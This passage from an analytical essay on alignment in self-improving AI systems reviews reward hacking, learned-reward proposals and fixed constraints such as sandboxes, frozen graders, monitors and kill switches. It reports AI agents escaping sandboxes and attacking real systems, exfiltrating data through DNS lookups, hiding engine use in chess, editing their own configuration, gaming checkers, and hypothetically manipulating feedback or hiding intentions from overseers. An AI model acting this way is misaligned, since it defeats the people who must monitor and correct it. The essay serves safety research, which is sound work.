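The best-known example outside the laboratory is the OpenClaw agent that reportedly scheduled a nightly job to add instructions to its own configuration file, SOUL.md. Sheth and colleagues cite it as evidence that alignment can drift, but their account relies on a report attributed to CrewClaw, so the incident should count as unconfirmed.

The story is technically plausible. Sheth and colleagues mention "Self-Evolve" add-ons for OpenClaw that let an agent change its instructions and memory without asking the user, and SEABench's agents made similar edits under observation. If the user had installed such an add-on, the agent was doing something the user had allowed, even if they had forgotten about it. Confirming the story would require the file's edit history, the record of who created the nightly job, and a comparison of the agent's behaviour with and without the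 added lines.

If the report is accurate, it describes a change of instructions. Restoring the old file might have been enough to reverse it.

### Reward hacking and changed goals

New goals are harder to detect, because an agent can behave as though it has one when it is only following a bad example. Shao and colleagues describe what they call deployment-time reward hacking, in which an agent's records show that an action tends to earn good feedback, and the agent repeats it where it does not help. In one test, a medical agent's records showed satisfied users whom it had reassured and told to breathe deeply. It gave the same advice to someone who had been shot.

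The researchers built 40 such cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, and tested seven leading models on them. On average, the models chose the action that had earned good feedback, against the interests of the user or the business, in 71.8% of cases. Without the memories, they never did. A reminder to treat the memories as references reduced the rate to 51.4%. The researchers wrote the misleading histories themselves, so these figures measure how easily a bad history can mislead a model but not how often agents acquire one.

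A service agent built up a history through simulated conversations with customers. It behaved steadily for 50 rounds, so a check at that point would have found nothing wrong. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. By round 60, its safety had collapsed.

This agent acted as though it cared more about high ratings than about serving the business. But its weights had not changed, and models without such memories did not behave this way. A new goal in the stronger sense would persist after the memory was deleted and affect the agent's behaviour in situations unrelated to refunds.

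Shao and colleagues contrast their findings with "emergent misalignment", in which a model fine-tuned on insecure code becomes misaligned in other areas too. Researchers chose the insecure examples deliberately, but a system that grades its own work could end up with similar training data by mistake if its grader gave full marks to insecure programs.

It is uncertain whether the damage would then spread as widely. The Absolute Zero models became less likely to refuse harmful requests, but losing some of their caution would explain this just as well as learning to cheat their checker or acquiring a new goal. None of these experiments establishes that a self-training system acquired a lasting goal of its own, and most of them could not have detected one. They mainly counted refusals and unsafe actions, and a model with a new goal might still refuse to write malware.

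## Human-approved goals placed above learned rewards

If a system's behaviour can drift while it trains itself, people need a way to keep correcting it. In one proposal, people approve a broad goal, such as getting fitter, and the system works out the detailed rewards and tasks that serve it. People step in when the system's version of the goal goes wrong. If this works, people could direct a great deal of learning with a small amount of guidance.

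### Silver and Sutton's two-level reward

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton predict that AI agents will soon learn mostly from their own experience instead of from human data. Silver worked on AlphaGo, and Sutton made the observation about computing power that Clune relies on.

Silver and Sutton object to rewards based on "human prejudgement", in which an expert rates a plan before anyone knows how it will turn out. An agent trained this way can't discover strategies that the expert fails to appreciate. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure consequences. For a cake, a grounded reward could come from someone who has eaten it, rather than from an expert who has only read the recipe.

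No single measurement would suit every user, so the proposed reward function is a neural network. For the goal "improve my fitness", the network might combine the user's heart rate, sleep and step count. For "help me learn Spanish", it might use exam results. Feedback from users, such as how satisfied they are, adjusts the network. The agent learns to raise the combined signals, while the network learns which combination leads to satisfied users. In the earlier notation, the user's feedback is F and the learned combination is g.

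In an example with invented numbers, Reward 1 gives one point per thousand recorded steps. Reward 2 gives half a point per thousand recorded steps and two points per hour of sleep.

| What the agent does | Steps walked | Steps recorded | Sleep | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | User's satisfaction (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urges long walks late at night | 20,000 | 20,000 | 5 h | 20 | 20 | 3 |
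| Suggests shorter walks and an early night | 10,000 | 10,000 | 8 h | 10 | 21 | 8 |
| Asks little and inflates the step count | 3,000 | 30,000 | 8 h | 30 | 31 | 9, until the user finds out |

Suppose the agent has not yet discovered that it can inflate the count. Under reward 1, it urges long walks, and the exhausted user gives it 3 out of 10. The network switches to reward 2, and the agent starts recommending an early night. Silver and Sutton have this kind of correction in mind, and think it could even stop a paperclip maximiser, because signs of human concern would change the reward before the factories consumed the Earth's resources. People similarly set goals for one another and revise them after somebody exploits them. Silver and Sutton concede that, as with people, there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

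The scheme breaks down in the third row, where the agent can inflate the count. Both rewards favour doing so, and a user who trusts the app is happier than ever, so their feedback strengthens the fault. Feedback on outcomes can correct a learned reward that leads to behaviour people dislike, but if the behaviour wins their approval, feedback can correct the reward only if people find out what is happening while they can still fix it.

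Silver and Sutton say in a footnote that one may also view human feedback as the agent's single overall objective, with the learned reward as a means of maximising it. On this view, the user approved the goal "improve my fitness", but the system's top-level goal is for the user to report being satisfied.

### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that powerful AI will probably learn in roughly this way. But he thinks the proposal would produce an agent that cooperates only while doing so serves its own goals.

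Byrnes pictures the network as choosing weights for 100 signals, though he admits the paper's description is vague and he may have misread it. A sufficiently capable agent could exploit any combination of signals. It could force the user to exercise, attach the step tracker to a paint shaker, or bribe whoever runs the Spanish exam. If every combination leads to something dangerous, choosing cleverly between them doesn't help. Byrnes calls the set of options a "100-dimensional snake pit". Using human feedback as the reward doesn't solve the problem either, because the agent could score better by pressuring or manipulating people into approving.

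Developers currently deal with such problems by switching the agent off, changing the reward and trying again. Byrnes expects this approach to keep working for some time and to make a lot of money. This approach would fail once an agent could plan well enough to treat its developers' intervention as an obstacle. Such an agent might hide its intentions until nobody could switch it off.

Byrnes also worries that an agent may not pursue its reward at all in unfamiliar situations. Agents of this type choose plans using a learned estimate of future reward, which can be wrong about plans they have never tried. Training corrects the estimate only after the agent carries out a plan, which is too late if the plan was to copy itself elsewhere or edit its own reward function. Byrnes compares this to people who refuse an addictive drug. The drug would activate the brain's reward system, but they act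 on a learned judgement that taking it would be bad.

### How well the objection holds up

Much depends on Byrnes's claim that every available reward is dangerous. He supports it with examples, not a proof, and it is false for weak agents. In the fitness example, reward 2 works well until the agent learns to falsify the step count. His argument is therefore about much more capable agents, which nobody has built.

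The proposal also seems to expect too much from a small amount of feedback. In the earlier example based on Marklund and colleagues' formula, the designer of a capable agent had to supply 4 million bits of information about their preferences. A rating on a ten-point scale carries at most 3.3 bits, so the designer would need to give at least 1.2 million ratings if they used ratings alone. The formula may overstate the requirement, but Silver and Sutton do not say where the remaining information would come from. They also do not explain what the network should do when signals conflict, a gap also identified in *Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026), a blog post about the proposal.

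Silver gave a partial reply in a podcast that Byrnes quotes. He said that a system whose overall goal was human well-being would notice people's distress and change its reward as soon as it made too many paperclips. He added that he did not claim to have the answers and that much research remained. His reply is reasonable for harms that upset people early, while they can still act. Byrnes responds that an agent rewarded for fewer signs of distress could also suppress the signs.

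A commenter on Byrnes's essay argued that reward hacking would also make agents less useful, so companies would have to solve it before they could build very capable ones. Byrnes replied that companies could get by with a reward button. Someone tells the agent to earn a billion dollars, waits until the money is in the bank, checks how the agent earned it, and only then presses the button. This would work until the agent could seize the button. He added that it would not work for alignment research, because people would press the button for a convincing argument even if it was wrong.

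As this exchange shows, outcome feedback is useful when people can delay their approval until they discover a failure, but not when they may never discover it. In the fitness example, a user who withheld ratings until after a timed run would probably catch the inflated step count.

Silver and Sutton suggest that the slowness of real-world trials might limit how fast AI improves itself, but it would also slow the correction of a bad reward. Outcome feedback also arrives only after the agent has acted. An expert who reviews plans in advance may reject some brilliant ones, as Silver and Sutton complain, but can also reject a plan to bribe an examiner before the agent carries it out.

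Byrnes's objection succeeds against the proposal as written, because the proposal does not protect against an agent that manipulates its feedback. The objection does not show that every learned reward must fail, and Byrnes himself thinks a solution probably exists. In a later essay, *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he stresses that designers write reward functions in code rather than natural language, so they cannot just tell the agent to be kind. A designer could have the code consult a language model that has learned about kindness from human writing. The agent would then try to satisfy that model's judgement, which might differ from people's.

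### OMNI: a model's sense of what is interesting

*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model's judgement to choose tasks. Its approved goal is, roughly, to learn as many interestingly different skills as possible.

OMNI first measures learning progress, which is how much an agent's success rate on a task has recently changed. Tasks with more progress get more practice. But an agent can make progress indefinitely on trivial variations, such as arranging cutlery in slightly different ways. OMNI therefore gives a language model a list of what the agent can already do and asks which other tasks people would find interesting. It then multiplies the weight of every task the model judges boring by 0.001.

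For example, collecting seven pieces of wood might have a weight of 0.3 and making a stone pickaxe a weight of 0.1. Without the filter, the agent would practise collecting wood 75% of the time. If the model classifies this task as boring, the task's weight falls to 0.0003 and the agent practises it 0.3% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues tested OMNI in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. They chose 15 tasks as interesting and added 90 boring ones, each of which repeated an interesting task several times. They also added 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. The table shows how many tasks the agent learned to complete at least 20% of the time.

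| How the system chose tasks | All achievable tasks learned (of 105) | Interesting tasks learned (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 |
| By learning progress and the filter | 82 | 14 |

The filter also helped the agent learn more of the boring tasks, even though the agent hardly practised them. It worked nearly as well as a perfect filter that used the researchers' own labels, but those labels mostly tested whether the model could recognise repetition. The filter still worked in other versions of the experiment, where the boring tasks were combinations of interesting ones or the same tasks under different names. These results don't show that the model can recognise which of two new skills is more worthwhile, which people might disagree about.

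In a simulated kitchen, GPT-4 proposed the tasks and wrote code to check whether the agent had completed them. The agent learned 13 tasks, compared with 2 when the system added random tasks and chose among them by learning progress. Most of the random tasks were too hard, so the comparison is stronger evidence of GPT-4's ability to suggest achievable tasks than of its ability to judge which tasks are interesting.

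### OMNI-EPIC: the model writes the rewards too

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) lets a language model set more of the objective. The model proposes a task in words, then writes code for the simulated world, the reward and the conditions for ending an attempt. The same world can serve different objectives. For example, one reward might encourage a robot to kick a ball into a moving target, while another might penalise it for letting the ball touch the target.

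A second filter compares each proposal with the most similar tasks in an archive and discards it if it is not interestingly new. The robot then trains on the surviving task, and separate generated code checks whether it succeeded. If the robot failed, the model can rewrite the reward or simplify the world and try again, up to a fixed limit.

Faldor and colleagues argue that the success check is less vulnerable to reward hacking than the reward, because the robot does not train on it. Separating the two is sensible, but the check still determines which tasks enter the archive as solved, and later tasks build on those. Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a faulty check will pass a robot that hasn't done the task. If each failed attempt independently had a 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of three would pass is about 27%.

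In a study, 50 participants' judgements of whether the robot had succeeded agreed with the generated checks only 72.7% of the time. In one run, the system recorded 16 successes and 6 failures and discarded one task as uninteresting.

OMNI-EPIC produced significantly more varied tasks than versions without the archive or the interest filters. It also scored higher on a version of Enhanced POET's measure of progress. But this version counts a task only if a language model classifies it as interesting, which favours a system that already uses a language model to select interesting tasks. Human ratings of a random sample of tasks would have provided more independent evidence.

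Zhang and colleagues had already predicted that any model of interestingness would develop faults once a system optimised against it. For instance, training the task generator to pass the filter might teach it to write exciting descriptions of useless tasks. They suggest updating the filter with new human judgements as often as necessary, but neither paper tests this.

A task can also be interesting but unsafe. Blocking a fire exit with moving boxes could be novel, achievable and useful for learning, while practising an emergency stop for the fiftieth time would seem boring. Hughes and colleagues treat interestingness as a choice about which features an observer wants to learn to predict. They argue that human observers must take priority for safety, because a superhuman system might keep finding its own discoveries learnable after people could no longer follow them. A frozen language model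 can stand in for those observers only to the extent that it detects what they would.

### Giving a robot a purpose

A household robot that chooses its own goals might spend weeks learning to spin saucepan lids when its owner wants it to put away the shopping. If a kitchen offers 1,000 possible goals and the owner cares about 20, a robot that divides its practice equally among all 1,000 will spend only 2% of it on those 20.

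*Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* (Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues, 2024) proposes separating what people want from what the robot represents. A purpose is what a designer or user wants, such as fruit sorted into different containers. A desire is the robot's internal version of that purpose, and it should apply in any setting. In a particular kitchen, the desire leads to specific goals, such as bananas in the basket and pineapples in the case.

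Baldassarre and colleagues call a desire a "need" if designers build it in directly, such as keeping the battery charged, and a "mission" if the robot learns it from its user. Alignment means that the purpose and the desire specify the same result in every setting.

A learned mission could fail this test even if a human approved the right purpose and saw the right result. Suppose a robot watches its owner sort yellow bananas and red apples, and learns to sort by colour instead of by kind of fruit. The owner approves the purpose of sorting by kind and sees a correct result. The next week there are green apples and green pears, and the robot puts them all in the same bowl.

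Baldassarre and colleagues call this the "purpose-desire alignment problem" and leave it unsolved. They note that learning a mission requires a built-in criterion, such as a need to find out what the user wants. Designers therefore still have to get at least one objective right by hand. They suggest that purposes could include not hurting people or breaking things, but say the broader problem of aligning AI with human values is outside the paper's scope.

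*Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes* (2025) later put part of this idea into practice. A robot converts a spoken purpose into text and identifies the objects in front of it. A language model then picks out the relevant objects, and the robot concentrates its exploration on them. This should reduce wasted practice. But knowing that a glass bowl is relevant to sorting fruit does not teach the robot to handle it gently, so the purpose has more effect on which objects the robot explores than on how it handles them.

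### What people can learn from checking a sample

In all these proposals, the system generates far more rewards or tasks than anyone could approve one by one. People can still check a random sample. Suppose a system generates 10,000 objectives, and reviewers examine 300 and find nothing wrong. If a fraction p of the generator's objectives are faulty, the chance of this happening is

> (1 − p)³⁰⁰

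With p = 1%, this is about 4.9%. A clean sample of 300 therefore gives 95% confidence that the fault rate is at most about 1%, which still allows roughly 100 faulty objectives among the 10,000. A clean sample of 3,000 would reduce the limit to about 0.1%, or 10 faulty objectives. To be 95% confident that there were none, reviewers would have to check 9,500, because a single faulty objective would have a 5% chance of being among the 500 they left out.

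These figures assume that reviewers recognise every fault they see. If they notice only half, finding no faults in a sample of 300 is still consistent with a fault rate of about 2%. For some objectives they may notice even fewer, since the reward that taught a robot to drag its hip looked fine when read.

The calculation also applies only to the generator that produced the sample. If the system updates itself after the first 300 objectives and its fault rate rises to 5%, the next 9,700 would contain about 485 faulty ones, and the earlier clean sample would not reflect the increase. The method that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose for checking a trained model has the same limit.

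Repeating the audit after every update is better, but a clean result is less convincing when there have been many audits. A generator with a 1% fault rate has about a 5% chance of passing a 300-item audit. If 20 such versions are each audited once, there is about a 64% chance that at least one passes. If a developer keeps revising a generator until it passes, the final audit is therefore much weaker evidence than it appears.

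Random samples can also mislead if the system then chooses among its objectives. Suppose only 1% of 10,000 candidate rewards are faulty, but the faulty ones produce the highest scores because they let agents cheat. A search that keeps the top scorer will always pick a faulty reward. The audit can therefore be accurate about the average candidate but provide almost no information about the one that trains the next agent.

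Rare faults may also be the most harmful. If one objective in 10,000 would cause a disaster, a sample of 300 has a 97% chance of including no such objective. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe two self-driving models, one of which imitates human drivers slightly better on wide roads but responds worse to rare hazards. That model can score better on average because hazards are uncommon. They recommend testing responses to hazards as a separate requirement, so that good performance on ordinary roads can't offset a crash.

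Reviewers can divide their effort in the same way. If 200 of the 10,000 objectives involve giving people medicine, they could check all 200 and use their other 100 checks on the rest. If those 100 checks found no faults, the fault rate among the remaining 9,800 could still be as high as about 3%, or roughly 290 faulty objectives. That limit is higher than before, but reviewers would have examined every objective in the most dangerous group. This is usually a good trade if people know which group is dangerous, but it doesn't help with hazards that nobody has thought to list.

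### When approval still means something

Approving a high-level goal gives a person little control unless the goal rules something out. "Learn interestingly different skills" rules out collecting a seventh piece of wood, but not blocking a fire exit. People can test a goal by adding unacceptable objectives to the generator's output and checking whether the system rejects them. If it accepts them all, the approved goal has not constrained it as people intended.

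People also need to be able to tell when the system violates the goal. A Spanish learner can check their progress by talking to a Spaniard, regardless of their exam results. Someone who asks for a safe design for a new AI system may have no comparable test, in which case their satisfaction with the answer is poor evidence that the design is safe. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that people will have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents act on their own for long periods, and that agents which reason in less human ways may be harder to interpret. Both changes would make violations harder to notice.

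The system must not be able to change what the goal means without people knowing. In Silver and Sutton's scheme, the words "improve my fitness" can stay the same while the network gradually shifts weight from sleep to recorded steps, and the user who approved those words has no reason to review them. If developers kept each version of the reward, they could search for situations where the old and new versions favour different actions, and ask the user which is right. For the fruit-sorting robot, they could use green apples and green pears, because sorting by kind and sorting by colour give the same result for yellow bananas and red apples. The owner could say which sorting is right without knowing anything about neural networks.

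## Which fixed outer constraints still work

Comparing a system's old and new rewards is useful only if the system can't tamper with the comparison. Developers therefore use fixed outer constraints, which are limits that the system's own learning can't change, such as a sandbox, a frozen grader or a ban on certain edits. All the systems below had at least one such constraint, and most still went wrong in some way.

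| System | What it generated | What stayed fixed | What failed | What caught the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POET | Obstacle courses | The walkers' reward and bodies, and the limits on difficulty | It ran out of new courses | A count of new courses solved |
| DiscoRL | A learning rule | The games and their scores | Nothing reported | – |
| Eureka, running robot | A reward function | The task score and the simulator | The robot dragged its hip and fell on a real floor | A test on the real floor |
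| Absolute Zero | Programming puzzles | The Python checker | The models refused fewer harmful requests | Other researchers' safety tests |
| Self-training by majority vote | An answer key | The questions and the voting rule | The model gave almost every question the same answer | Problems with known answers |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, tool-use experiment | The agent's code | The language model and the checker | Agent 114 got a perfect score without fixing the problem | People reading its code changes |
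| Hyperagents, poisoned benchmark | The agent's instructions and its editing procedure | The language model and the evaluator | Later versions skipped certificate checks | Harmless tasks from outside the benchmark |
| OMNI-EPIC | Tasks, worlds, rewards and success checks | The language model | The success checks often disagreed with people | 50 participants' judgements |

The score that drove the search did not reveal the fault in any of these cases. A search gets rid of many faults that lower its score, so the faults that survive mostly raise the score or don't affect it. The score can also be accurate and still miss the problem. For example, Python could grade all of Absolute Zero's answers correctly while the models became less likely to refuse requests for malware.

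Whether a constraint still works once a system learns its objectives depends on what the constraint requires. Some constraints require only a barrier that holds, while others require someone to detect violations or identify the system's goals.

### Limits on access and resources

A computer with no internet connection can't send an email, whatever reward the agent running on it is pursuing. Limits on network access, computing time, money and file permissions don't require anyone to understand the objective, so they work as well for DiscoRL's unreadable rule as for Eureka's readable code.

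Barriers such as network isolation depend on somebody building them correctly, and in 2026 this went wrong repeatedly. In July, agents in an internal OpenAI cyber evaluation exploited a previously unknown software flaw to escape isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* (2026) distinguishes this escape from cases where the barrier had a gap from the start. For example, in a test that the security company Irregular ran for OpenAI, the model's instructions said it had no internet access, but it did. The name of a fictional target happened to match a real website, which the model then attacked.

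Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cyber evaluation runs and found three cases in which models had reached real systems. That is about one in 47,000, but laboratories do many runs. At least two of the affected organisations had not noticed anything until Anthropic told them.

OpenAI has since rebuilt its research systems. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), its frontier models now train without live internet access, inside sandboxes and virtual machines, on a cluster cut off from the internet. Teams of its strongest models continually test these barriers by trying to break out, so the barriers are tested against the abilities they have to contain. OpenAI still concludes that it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

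Developers can also withdraw a job's access to a model while the job is running. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system OpenAI introduced in November. Every research job needs Control Room's permission to get output from a model, and once somebody revokes that permission, the output stops within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, it refuses all requests. The check runs in the software that serves the models, so an agent that rewrote its own job's code would not remove the check. This is close to the unmodifiable component that Zhang and colleagues suggested for halting a self-editing agent.

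But as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out, the 35 seconds begin only after a person or a monitoring system decides to intervene. Even if the kill switch works, using it in time depends on detecting the problem.

A sandbox also does not prevent harm from anything people take out of it. The search that produced agent 114 could run quite safely in isolation, and any harm would begin when somebody used the agent for real work.

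### Why a search works against a detector

Frozen evaluators and bans on certain behaviour depend on detection. In the earlier notation, the search now has to find

> ĝ = argmax F(p(g)), over all g in G with C(p(g)) ≤ c

where C is the measured amount of violation and c is the most that people will accept. The search keeps the highest scorer among the candidates that pass. C includes only the violations that the detector picks up, so a candidate can also pass by breaking the rule where the detector doesn't look.

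In the vacuum cleaner example, suppose a camera counts broken vases and the limit is zero. Robot B removes 95 grams of dirt but breaks two vases in view of the camera, so the search has to reject it. The careful robot, which removes 90 grams, would then win. But suppose robot D removes 94 grams and breaks vases only behind the sofa, where the camera can't see. It passes the test and beats the careful robot by 4 grams. Nobody designed D to fool the camera. Careless cleaning is faster, and behind the sofa is the only place where a robot can do it and still pass.

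The more candidates the search tries, the more likely it is to include a robot like D. If each candidate independently has a 0.1% chance of violating the limit undetected, the chance that at least one of n candidates does so is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Candidates | Chance of at least one undetected violation |
|---|---|
| 80 (one run of the Darwin Gödel Machine) | 8% |
| 400 (Eureka's maximum for one task) | 33% |
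| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% |

The chance that a search selects an undetected violator depends on whether violations raise the score. If they don't affect it, the winner among 1,000 candidates has about a 0.1% chance of being an undetected violator, the same as a candidate picked at random. If violators always outscore honest candidates, the chance is 63%. Reducing it to 5% would require a detector that misses only about one violator per 20,000 candidates. To keep the same 5% chance in a search ten times as large, the detector would have to miss one-tenth as many violators per candidate.

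Real candidates are rarely independent. Versions of a self-editing agent inherit code from earlier versions, so an undetected violation in one can spread to all its descendants. Training can also be worse than random sampling, because each update moves the model towards whatever scored well, including violations the detector missed.

A small experiment suggests how much a model can gain by violating a constraint. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that a chess match would test its ability. In all 20 attempts, the model used a chess engine, winning 19 games and drawing one, and never disclosed the engine use in its final output. Hoang then defined "your own ability" as what the model could work out for itself. In five attempts with this definition, the model never used the engine, and it lost.

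The clearer rule evidently helped, though five attempts without a violation are still consistent with a violation rate of up to about 45%. The results also show that a search that kept the winning attempts would select for using the engine.

A frozen evaluator can become a target even if the system can't edit it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents behind the Hugging Face attack seemed driven mainly by trying to understand the evaluation's scorer. OpenAI researchers use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that goes beyond the scenario a model has been given. They saw it increase in alignment tests, capability tests and games. They don't consider it harmful in itself, but a model would need it to get around its monitors.

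Researchers can try to measure whether training rewards violations. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for identifying the training pressures that make a trait more common. With a reliable version of this framework, developers might be able to remove the reward for a violation instead of relying on a detector to catch every case.

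### Keeping a detector out of the search

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

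One of its guidelines, which directly addresses search against a detector, is that automated graders should not see a model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before it acts or answers. Suppose a model writes that it will delete a failing test, and then does so. If the grader reads this and deducts points, training rewards the model for not cheating, but also for cheating without writing it down. If only a separate monitor reads the reasoning, leaving the plan out does not raise the model's score.

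This protection weakens if developers keep retraining a model until the monitor stops raising alarms, because retraining then selects for models that don't trigger the monitor.

Labs have also broken the rule by accident. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, graders had access to chains of thought during some of the training of recent OpenAI models, and Anthropic made the same mistake with several of its own. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not made its models harder to monitor, and the reviewer mostly agreed with the analysis.

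The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes other parts of the proposal. Developers should avoid rewarding reward hacks, review training data by hand as well as with AI agents, and track whether models recognise that they are being tested. They should also store records of agents' actions where nobody can edit them. Such records would have helped to expose agent 114. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment.

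Raj reports that by November, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. Approval still depends on the quality of the tests behind it. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests somebody built.

### Limits on permitted goals

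Developers could also let a system generate only certain kinds of goal, but then someone must be able to tell which kind each goal is. A program can check Eureka's code for forbidden variables, but it can't compare DiscoRL's weights with a list of permitted goals. Human approval of a broad goal doesn't replace this check if the system decides what the goal means in practice.

A large language model's training objective is spread over a huge number of tasks and graders, which outsiders have rarely been able to see. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that developers must be able to make with confidence, including that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control. Establishing this requires examining what training rewarded, because a model that behaved well in tests might still have had the incentive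 and not acted on it.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people working inside the company for four months, with access to selected training data and model checkpoints, and will publish a report on training incentives. The blogger thezvi welcomes the arrangement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but says it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged. OpenAI can also request redactions to protect confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

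Even a random sample of training tasks could easily miss a rare incentive. If the company chooses which tasks the assessors see, nobody can calculate the chance of missing one.

### Do fixed constraints cap progress?

Proponents of open-ended search can object that anything people fix will eventually limit what a system discovers. The original POET is evidence for this, since it ran out of new courses and produced more only after its designers gave it a way to draw more varied terrain. Absolute Zero's checker similarly restricts which programs the model can practise on.

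But systems can improve a great deal before they reach such limits. The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its score on SWE-bench while Zhang and colleagues kept everything outside the agent's code fixed. This shows that the system started below its limit, but eighty iterations are too few to show where that limit is.

The objection is most convincing against limits on tasks and goals, since these determine what a system can practise. It also applies to a frozen evaluator once the system gets nearly everything right. It has much less force against containment, because POET needed more varied courses, not a weaker sandbox. The exception is an agent meant to learn from the real world, like those Silver and Sutton describe, which can't do so in complete isolation.

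Containment mainly requires extra time and money. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. On a fixed budget, a laboratory could therefore run those models about 17% less. OpenAI had also paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks.

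In September, a model in training reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its network restrictions, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. OpenAI says its new requirements also slow model releases. These delays are substantial for a company with fast-moving rivals, but so far they have not led to a permanent stop.

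Marklund and colleagues argue that an agent with a fixed objective that scores only outcomes needs a cap on its capability, and that the right cap prevents catastrophe while still letting the agent produce something valuable. In their example, a coding agent manages an electricity grid. An agent that made random changes would be unlikely to do much harm, because even writing a change that the company accepts takes considerable skill. The danger comes from an agent skilled enough to pursue the wrong objective thoroughly. Their theorem shows that a useful middle range of capability exists under the paper's assumptions, but a laboratory would still have to find it.

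Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have also proposed a cap, published a few hours after Amodei set out his own proposals on the pace of development. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they want shared standards to limit how far AI may exceed human abilities, with limits that can change as safety techniques improve. They argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand.

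The proposed limits would use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests. Perplexity alone would have missed the Darwin Gödel Machine's entire improvement, because the language model inside the agent never changed. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the measure also misses gains from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between laboratories.

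### Do old constraints lose their meaning?

Critics worry instead that a constraint can stay in place but stop protecting anyone. Sheth and colleagues argue that constraints suited to an early stage may become ineffective as a system acquires new skills. Pu and colleagues add that when a system changes how it improves itself, people need to reassess the tests and safeguards that govern later updates.

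OpenAI's recent experience supports these constraints. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model for long-running tasks failed in ways the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and restored limited use. It is also rewriting its main safety document, the Preparedness Framework, as its models approach or cross the thresholds it sets. Much of the document dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

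This objection applies most strongly to frozen evaluators and lists of forbidden behaviour, because people can only test for violations they have thought of. It also applies to limits on goals, since a learned reward can change while the approved wording of the goal stays the same.

Limits on access last longer, but they can also become outdated. Computers use the domain name system (DNS) to look up website addresses, and a model can use these seemingly harmless lookups to communicate with the outside. OpenAI's model did this in September. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that another model monitoring the training detected it. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

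A limit can lose its effect even if no system breaks it. Suppose developers let an agent work for one hour before a person reviews the results. If a later version works ten times as fast, it can do ten times as much before the review. To keep the original effect, developers would have to shorten the limit to six minutes.

The critics' objection is therefore a reason for people to keep revising constraints that stay fixed for the system, but not for letting the system revise them. To find out when a detector needs revision, people could plant known violations after each update to the system and count how many the detector catches. If it caught 95 out of 100 in the old version of the system but catches only 80 in the new one, it has become less reliable even though nobody has changed it. A steady 95 would be less conclusive, because the planted violations include only the kinds that people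 already know about.
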